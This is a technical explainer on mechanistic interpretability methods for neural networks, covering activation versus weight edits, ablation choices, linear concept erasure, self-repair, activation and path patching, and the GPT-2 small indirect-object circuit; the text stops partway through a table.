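# Editing activations and editing weights: how researchers intervene on the internals of neural networks

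## Activations, weights and the two ways to change them

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. The results of each step for a particular input are called activations. Researchers can change either the weights or the activations of a trained network and see how its output changes, to learn what a part of the network does. Such experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

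Anyone who has a model's files can list every weight and record every activation. But Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write down a whole language model as a single mathematical function and still not be able to explain what it does in a specific case. Editing one part at a time makes the problem more tractable, because researchers can ask what the output would have been if that part had been different.

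### One forward pass through a transformer

Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture of nearly all recent language models. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. For example, given the prompt "the Eiffel Tower is in", the model must predict what comes next. This example comes from *interventions*, a lecture in the course CS 221M on editing the internals of networks.

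Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token selects one row of the embedding matrix, a table that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at that position. Every layer then reads the stream and adds to it, in two steps. In simplified notation from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, which leaves out some rescaling operations, a layer computes

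x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ to the next layer.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns raw scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The head then takes the average of the value vectors in those shares, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. This is how information about "Eiffel Tower" can reach the position of "in". A layer has many heads, and their outputs simply add up.

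The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, computing σ(x·M₁)·M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are weight matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The entries of σ(x·M₁) are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

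Everything in this account is either an activation or a weight. The stream vectors, the queries, keys and values, and the neurons are activations, which the model computes anew for every prompt. The attention pattern A is also an activation, even though people often call its entries "attention weights". The embedding matrix, the matrices inside the heads, M₁, M₂ and the unembedding matrix are weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next.

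The final residual stream vector is the sum of the embedding and every head's and MLP's contribution, so researchers can remove or change one contribution while the others stay in the sum. But later layers also read the stream, and they compute their outputs from the changed vector. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through later layers. Passing the component's output straight through the unembedding matrix measures the direct effect. Measuring the indirect effect requires intervening on the component and letting the rest of the model run.

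### A network small enough to check by hand

CS 221M also includes a network that a reader can work through by hand. It takes two unequal whole numbers from 0 to 100 and returns the larger. Its only nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

- First layer: A = ReLU(x − y), B = ReLU(y − x), C = x, D = y.
- Second layer: E = ReLU(D − 100A), F = ReLU(C − 100B).
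- Output: E + F.

For the input (3, 5), A = ReLU(−2) = 0, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 5. Then E = ReLU(5 − 0) = 5 and F = ReLU(3 − 200) = 0, so the output is 5. For the input (8, 2), A = 6 and B = 0, which gives E = 0, F = 8 and an output of 8.

A and B act as switches. Whichever is positive shuts off the path carrying the smaller number by subtracting at least 100 from it. The other is 0, which leaves the other path open. This design is also why the inputs are restricted. With (4, 4), both switches are 0, so both paths stay open and the network returns 8.

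The letters A to F stand for activations. The weights are the constants: the 1 and −1 that form the differences, the −100 in the second layer, and the two 1s that add E to F.

### Changing a run or changing the network

Latent manipulation means changing a network's activations during a run without changing its weights. Weight manipulation means changing the weights themselves, so every later run uses the edited network.

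Suppose an experimenter doubles E during the run on (3, 5), and then, separately, changes the output weight on E from 1 to 2.

| Input | Unedited output | After doubling E in the (3, 5) run only | After changing the weight on E to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| (4, 9) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| (8, 2) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two edits give the same answer on (3, 5). Their answers differ on (4, 9), because the weight edit applies to every input on which E is active. On (8, 2), E is 0 and the weight edit has no visible effect, although the network's weights have changed. A researcher who tests a weight edit on only a few prompts can therefore miss most of what it does.

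An activation edit lasts as long as the code that makes it is in place, and removing that code restores the original model. The code can apply the edit to a single run or to every prompt. A weight edit changes the model's files, so any copy of those files includes it. *SALVE* (2025) contrasts temporary adjustments at inference time (when a trained model is in use) with durable edits to the weights, and proposes a way to get from the first to the second.

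The two also differ in precision. An activation edit can pick out one prompt, one layer and one token position, say the vector at "Tower" in layer 10. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position of every prompt, so a weight edit cannot be that selective by itself. Its precision lies in which parameters it touches. In what Zhang and colleagues call targeted optimization, the editor picks a subset w of the weights, freezes the others and updates w by gradient descent on a small set of examples:

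w(new) = w − η · ∇L(w)

where L measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour and η sets the size of the step. An edit can also do without training. One option, which *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes as the most direct, is to project a single direction out of the matrices that write into the residual stream.

A deeper reason to distinguish the two kinds of edit is that, according to Sharkey and colleagues, the parameters implement a network's mechanisms, together with the nonlinearities and the rest of the architecture, while activations only interact with those mechanisms. They complain that the field has concentrated on activations and paid little attention to how the weights produce the structure found in them.

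For image generators such as GANs (generative adversarial networks, which turn a random vector into a picture), "latent space" often means the space of input vectors, and moving through it means choosing a different input. Here the term means the space of a model's internal activations, as it does in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025). Switching on a unit inside an image generator is therefore latent manipulation, but feeding the generator a different random vector is not.

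### Mediation, necessity and sufficiency

Researchers can describe a network in the language of causal inference because they can set any of its activations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this for a small feedforward network. The input X comes from outside, and each layer is an equation: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂). An intervention overrides one or more of these equations. In the maximum network, H₁ consists of A to D, and H₂ consists of E and F. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input with the same edit always gives the same result, and any difference from the unedited run comes from the edit.

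A mediator is a variable on the causal path from input to output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the whole field around this idea and measure a mediator's importance by its indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output, x is the input, z₁ is the mediator's natural value, and "do" marks a value z₂ that the experimenter imposes. On the input (3, 5), replacing D = 5 with 4 lowers the output from 5 to 4, an indirect effect of 1. Replacing B = 2 with 7 leaves the output unchanged, an indirect effect of 0. B keeps F shut in this run, but any positive whole number would do the same. An indirect effect therefore depends on both the component and the replacement value. According to Mueller and colleagues, the usual replacements are a value from a different input, an average over many inputs,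 or zero.

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. The standard test is ablation, in which researchers remove the component's contribution and measure how much the behaviour degrades. A component is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without help from the rest of the network. Researchers test this by ablating everything else, or by activation patching, which copies the component's activation into a run that would otherwise produce a different output.

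These claims are independent of each other. For (3, 5), D is necessary, because removing its 5 changes the output. But D = 5 is not sufficient for an output of 5. Writing it into the run on (8, 2) leaves the output at 8, because A = 6 blocks the path through E. The pair E = 5, F = 0 is sufficient, since writing it into any run gives 5. Redundancy can make a component sufficient but not necessary. If the network had a second copy of E, and the output layer took the larger of the two copies before adding F, either copy would be enough without the other, and removing only one would not change the output.

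Real models may contain a lot of this. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which experimenters could deactivate many attention heads with little observable effect on important kinds of performance. A null result from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Each claim about a component also holds only for the inputs tested. For example, D is necessary on (3, 5) but makes no difference on (8, 2) unless someone raises it above 600.

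### Why reading an activation is not enough

Reading activations without changing them takes less effort than editing them. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe is accurate, the activations there contain information about that property, but the network may not use it.

In the maximum network, a probe that adds C and D recovers the sum x + y exactly on every input, but no later step computes the sum or depends on it. Raising C from 3 to 4 in the run on (3, 5) changes the sum in the first layer from 8 to 9, while the output stays at 5. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

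*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, the behaviour in which a chat model declines a request. If a probe on some layer accurately predicts whether the model will refuse, this shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. Earlier layers might encode some other concept that affects both the layer's activations and the decision. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the refusal rate changes.

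Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to suggest hypotheses, then test those hypotheses with causal interventions. Millière and Buckner adopt a stricter philosophical standard, under which an activation pattern represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and the model can get the feature wrong. Ordinary probing provides evidence only about the first condition.

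### Measuring what an edit did

The maximum network outputs one number, but a language model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of tokens, so an experimenter has to choose what to compare before and after the edit.

The logit difference is the score of one candidate token minus the score of another, for example "Paris" minus "Berlin" after a prompt about the capital of France. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It suits a sharp question, because it responds only to the balance between the two answers. The KL divergence compares whole distributions. If P(t) is the original probability of token t and Q(t) the probability after the edit, then

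KL = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

with the sum over the entire vocabulary. It is zero when the edit leaves every probability as it was, and positive otherwise.

Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree badly. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Berlin" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and an edit changes these to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. "Paris" is still twice as likely as "Berlin", so the logit difference stays at about 0.69, even though most of the probability has moved to other answers. The KL divergence does reflect this change, and is about 0.79 if "everything else" is a single token. However, it does not show which answer gained probability.

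### Concepts as directions, and superposition

Many edits target directions in activation space rather than parts of the architecture such as neurons or heads. The linear representation hypothesis, which Bartoszcze and colleagues treat as the foundation for this kind of editing, holds that a network encodes high-level concepts as directions or subspaces in that space. The further a vector extends along a concept's direction, the stronger the concept. The early evidence came from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If a concept has a direction, a researcher can remove that direction from an activation, or add it as a steering vector to push behaviour towards the concept.

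The weak form of the hypothesis is that networks encode some concepts this way, and the strong form is that they encode all concepts this way. Sharkey and colleagues count the success of linear probes and steering as support for the weak form, and cite work showing that the strong form is false for some models.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions and relying on only a few concepts being active at once. For example, a plane can hold three directions 120 degrees apart. Adding one unit along any of them lowers the reading along each of the other two by half a unit. On a larger scale, this overlap makes single neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

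Superposition means that edits can have side effects. Bartoszcze and colleagues warn that intervening on one part of the latent space may alter other representations and reduce the model's capability and coherence, and that several interventions at once may amplify or cancel each other. Superposition is itself unproven, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether it is fundamentally true of networks or just a useful way to think about them.

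### Where the methods came from

When Rumelhart and colleagues published their account of backpropagation in 1986, they checked what their network had learned by inspecting every activation and weight. Mueller and colleagues call this arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers hardly needed experiments to understand networks of that size, but connectionists in the 1980s did disable units at random, and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in injured brains. Later, researchers began using targeted ablations, disabling the units thought to serve some function to see whether that function suffered. Millière and Buckner compare this to the study of brain lesions in neuroscience. Other researchers pruned networks until they were small enough to inspect directly.

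Researchers began intervening on modern networks in about 2017. Bau and colleagues forced chosen neurons on or off in image generators, and a related study manipulated neurons in translation models. In 2020, Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to score neurons and attention heads in language models by their causal importance. Mueller and colleagues credit this work with popularising the approach. Methods for editing single facts in the weights developed over the same period. In 2021, De Cao, Aziz and Titov trained an auxiliary network to predict the weight change that would alter one fact in a language model without affecting its other answers. A year later, Meng and colleagues combined the two kinds of editing. They edited activations to trace how a model recalls facts, then rewrote facts in the weights of the MLP layers that the tracing identified.

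## Removing a component or a concept from the activations

Later layers take a component's output as input, so researchers who ablate the component must replace its output with another value. The result can depend as much on the replacement value as on the component.

### What to put in a component's place

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros, which tests what the network would do if the component added nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some set of inputs. This removes only the part of the output that varies between inputs, so it tests whether the network relies on the component's information about how this input differs from a typical one. Resample ablation uses the component's output from a run on another, randomly chosen input, so the value is realistic but belongs to the wrong input. Noise ablation adds random noise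 to the activation, which tests how well a behaviour persists when the signal is corrupted.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Noise ablation is only partial, because the noisy value still depends on the input. Their own method, optimal ablation, inserts the constant that does the least damage:

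a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the normal output on input x, M(x, a) is the output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. It asks how well the rest of the network could do with no information from this component.

CS 221M uses the maximum network to show how zero ablation can mislead. On the input (3, 5), the switch B is normally 2, which keeps F shut. Setting B to zero opens F, so E = 5, F = 3 and the output is 8, which is neither of the two inputs. In this network, B = 0 means that x is at least y, so the ablation introduces false information instead of just removing information.

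The other replacements give different answers. If every pair of unequal numbers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the average of B is 17, and the constant with the lowest mean squared error is about 0.185.

| Replacement for B | Output on (3, 5) | Output on (8, 2) | Mean squared error over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Zero | 8 | 8 | 825 |
| Mean (17) | 5 | 0 | 2,525 |
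| Value from a random pair | 5 or 8 | 0 or 8 | 1,675 |
| Optimal constant (0.185) | 5 | 0 | about 530 |

Someone who tested only (3, 5) with mean ablation, or only (8, 2) with zero ablation, would conclude that B does nothing.

For language models, researchers usually consider zero ablation harsher than mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers, because they all read the same stream. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. But in the maximum network, the mean does three times as much damage as zero, because setting B to 17 shuts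 off F even when x is the larger number.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the component carried. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. Optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage, never does more damage than another total ablation. Any replacement that is independent of the input is a random draw from a set of constants, so its average damage is an average over those constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

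That extra damage was large when Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a task with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Standard ablations can thus exaggerate what a component contributes. However, optimal ablation requires finding the constant by gradient descent for each component and task, and the constant may be a value that the component never produces, as 0.185 is for B.

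### Removing one direction

A concept rarely has a component to itself, so researchers who want to remove a concept usually remove a direction. If r is a vector of length 1 and h is an activation, then

h′ = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h is how far h extends along r. Subtracting that multiple of r from h removes h's component along r and leaves the part at right angles to r unchanged. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then r·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new dot product, r·h′, is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

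This is zero ablation applied to a direction, and zero can be as misleading as it was for B. If the average value of r·h is m, subtracting r(r·h − m) gives the corresponding mean ablation. Either edit directly changes only the activations it is applied to, so later layers can write along r again. To prevent this, experimenters can repeat the projection at every layer or build it into the weights.

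### Erasing everything a linear reader can find

The harder problem is to find the right directions. An obvious method is to train a linear probe for the concept and project out the direction that it uses. But Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, observed that a new probe can often still recover the concept afterwards, because several directions may each carry part of it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the removal:

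1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix W to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. This classifier now gives the same scores for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on the embeddings of the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased words. At first a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance, but a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

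Each round for a two-class concept removes one dimension, along with any other information it carried. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, chosen from the means of the two classes, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did and disturbed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. One half of the proof uses the fact that the usual training losses are convex. A linear predictor's average loss on a class is then at least as high as its loss at the class mean. If all the classes share one mean, the predictor cannot beat a guess that ignores the input. The eraser therefore only has to make the means equal, and the method named in the title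 (least-squares concept erasure) does so with the smallest possible average squared change:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W is a whitening matrix, not a classifier. The formula subtracts the overall mean μ from x, and W rescales the result so that the activations vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a two-class concept, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space. Since the formula subtracts only deviations from μ, it resembles mean ablation more than zero ablation.

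The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that along some direction nouns have readings of −2 or 2 and verbs have readings of −1 or 1, all equally often. Both means are 0, so the eraser has nothing to remove, but squaring the reading separates the classes completely. Even without squaring, a cutoff that labels readings above 1.5 as nouns classifies three quarters of the words correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns average loss, not accuracy. The next layer of a transformer is nonlinear, so it may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot find. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove this information by projecting along the gradients of nonlinear probes, but it has no comparable proof that other probes or layers cannot recover the concept.

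The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, not necessarily to each part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of people from several professions, where an eraser may hide gender across the whole group but a classifier can still recover it among the nurses.

### Amnesic probing: does the model use what a probe can read?

One complaint about probes is that they show only what information is present. Erasure can test whether the model uses that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They used INLP to erase grammatical and other properties from the vectors that feed the final word-prediction step, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word.

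Deleting hundreds of directions could harm a model regardless of what those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The unedited model predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Linear probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
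| Dependency label (a word's grammatical relation) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The results for part of speech are the most convincing, because removing it did far more harm than removing random directions. A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but the model predicted words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with the effect of removal, although six points are few for such a test. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the lack of harm from removing them applies only to the final step.

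The evidence on dependency labels is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, since the random control lowered accuracy nearly as much. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine part of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other useful information along with the dependency labels. In a further test, the model had to predict hidden words, as in its training. Removing dependency labels and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%, so this comparison does not show whether the model uses the labels.

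A later comparison, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), confirms that INLP was the source of the problem. In two of its three cases, random projections hurt the model more than INLP did. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise. The reasoning behind amnesic probing therefore still holds, but the method needs an eraser that removes little besides the target.

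### When later layers make up for the loss

Another problem with ablation is that other components may partly make up for the missing one, an effect researchers call self-repair. A better replacement value does not solve this.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers compensate for an ablated one, using 1,209 factual prompts and Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 7B. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then the total effect of ablating the layer and letting the rest of the model run. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large because an ablation can also damage later layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before.

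McGrath and colleagues found two sources of compensation. Some later attention layers contributed more to the answer's logit, and some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Chinchilla 7B compensates in this way even though it was trained without dropout, which had been an earlier explanation for the effect because it switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy.

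Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads and ordinary training text instead of whole layers and factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers have found such repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

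Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a rescaling step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is enlarged. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, this happened in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation, measured on the tokens where the head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that the rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

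They traced another part to a small number of neurons that counteract earlier components. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. The net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x although the head's direct effect was x. The drop is smaller because the neuron's subtraction disappears too, not because another component compensates for the missing head.

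Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of this kind. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons, the core, that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then set the core to a series of values, or doses, written λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite version of the statement, and at λ = 0 it lies halfway between. If later components only switched on after a loss, their contributions would stay flat and then jump. Instead they roughly followed a straight line:

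contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they opposed the core's signal even in the unedited model.

A standard ablation also changes the signal by an uncontrolled amount. Suppose the core's activation is 4 on the true version of a statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting it to 0 on the true version gives λ = −3, three times as far from the midpoint as a full reversal. On the false version, the same edit gives λ = 3, which exaggerates the normal signal. An activation of zero therefore still carries a signal, as it did for B in the maximum network.

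The straight line predicted held-out doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one task at one token position and chose directions with readable links to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of opposing directions may not hold for other tasks, positions or directions. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two measurements used different components, tasks and edits, so it remains unclear how much rescaling matters in general.

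### Why a small effect does not mean an idle component

In the IOI task, three attention heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, help write the correct name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference between the right and the wrong name changed by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

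Ablating one component at a time therefore underestimates the importance of both groups, because other components take over when a name mover is removed, and the backups contribute little until then. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to distinguish from a useless component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation and gradient and an ablation effect of zero, and only removing the primary components reveals the difference.

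Their method does this by scoring each candidate as

score = size of its ablation effect with the primary set removed − size of its ablation effect in the intact model

The score picked out the eight backups at 0.941, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the result fell to about 0.40. A researcher must still identify the primary components first, so the method can only complete a partial explanation.

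"Dormant backup" and "standing opposition" could both describe the same component. On the line that Ahmad and colleagues propose, a component with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes nothing at λ = 1 and contributes 2 at λ = 0. It would look dormant in the unedited model, even though it was already responding to the core. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues tested on the IOI task, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

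Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a much reduced effect can still mark them as important. Borderline components are riskier, because a researcher may wrongly include or leave them out if self-repair compensates for some more than others. Researchers can look for this by measuring the direct effect alongside the total effect, ablating suspected substitutes together, or holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation.

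## Copying activations from one run into another

An ablation removes information from a run. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on a different prompt, so the experimenter can choose which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt carry several facts, such as the language being English and the landmark being the Colosseum. An ablation may disturb any of them. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language.

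### Three runs and a score

Patching requires two prompts that are as similar as possible but have different answers. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
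2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean value.

The experimenter repeats the third run for every component of interest, such as each attention head. A common score is the normalized logit difference:

score = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

where LD is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. To take invented numbers, suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so this one activation restores three quarters of the gap.

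In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show a real case with nearly the same prompts. They copied the layer-20 residual stream at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt, and the model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris". Passing the same vector straight through the unembedding matrix would not have predicted this change, because "France" came first and "Paris" only third.

Patching also works on models that process sound. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They copied the output of the first layer's MLP from a run on a vacuum cleaner into a run on rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the model changed its answer. Patching only the second layer's MLP, or only the third's, also changed the answer, but this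 does not show that the model needs any particular one of the three.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

In denoising, researchers copy clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. Noising is the reverse: they copy corrupted activations into a clean run to see which ones break the behaviour. Despite the names, neither has to involve random noise.

Heimersheim and Nanda use simple logic to show that the two directions can give different results. Suppose components A and B both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a later component C combines their outputs.

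| How C combines A and B | Denoising: clean A in the corrupted run | Noising: corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls from 1 to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises from 0 to 1 | C stays at 1 |

Denoising tests whether A is sufficient to restore the behaviour, which it is in the OR case but not in the AND case, where B's corrupted value keeps C at 0. Noising tests whether A is necessary to maintain the behaviour, which it is in the AND case but not in the OR case, where B's clean value is enough to keep C at 1. The same holds for B, so patching one component at a time in only one direction can miss both. In transformers, a head that depends on an earlier head can behave like an AND, and redundant backup heads can behave like an OR.

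Denoising a single component can restore a behaviour that also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines both words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Restoring only the head is not enough, since the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising, by contrast, shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary.

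### Patching a single path

An ordinary patch affects everything that later reads the patched component. Suppose patching head A changes the answer, and patching a later head B does too. A might act only through B, or it might write directly to the output while B also reads A's signal and amplifies it. Patching whole components cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers use path patching, which lets A's new value reach only one chosen receiver.

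Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method for attention heads. To measure how a sender affects a receiver, they

1. run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt, and store the activations from both;
2. run the original prompt with the sender at its altered value and every other head frozen at its original value, and record the value that the receiver would get;
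3. run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to that value, and let everything after it recompute.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through them. MLPs between sender and receiver still recompute, so a "direct" effect is one that passes through no other attention head. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final residual stream. If it is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the method to any number of paths and presents it as a formal way to state claims about localization.

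### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In their example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They were looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a behaviour.

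GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other in 99.3% of these prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. But the right name's average probability is 49%, because other words are also plausible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts exact next-token predictions on its own set of prompts, reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

For the altered prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

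| Class of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over when the name movers are missing |
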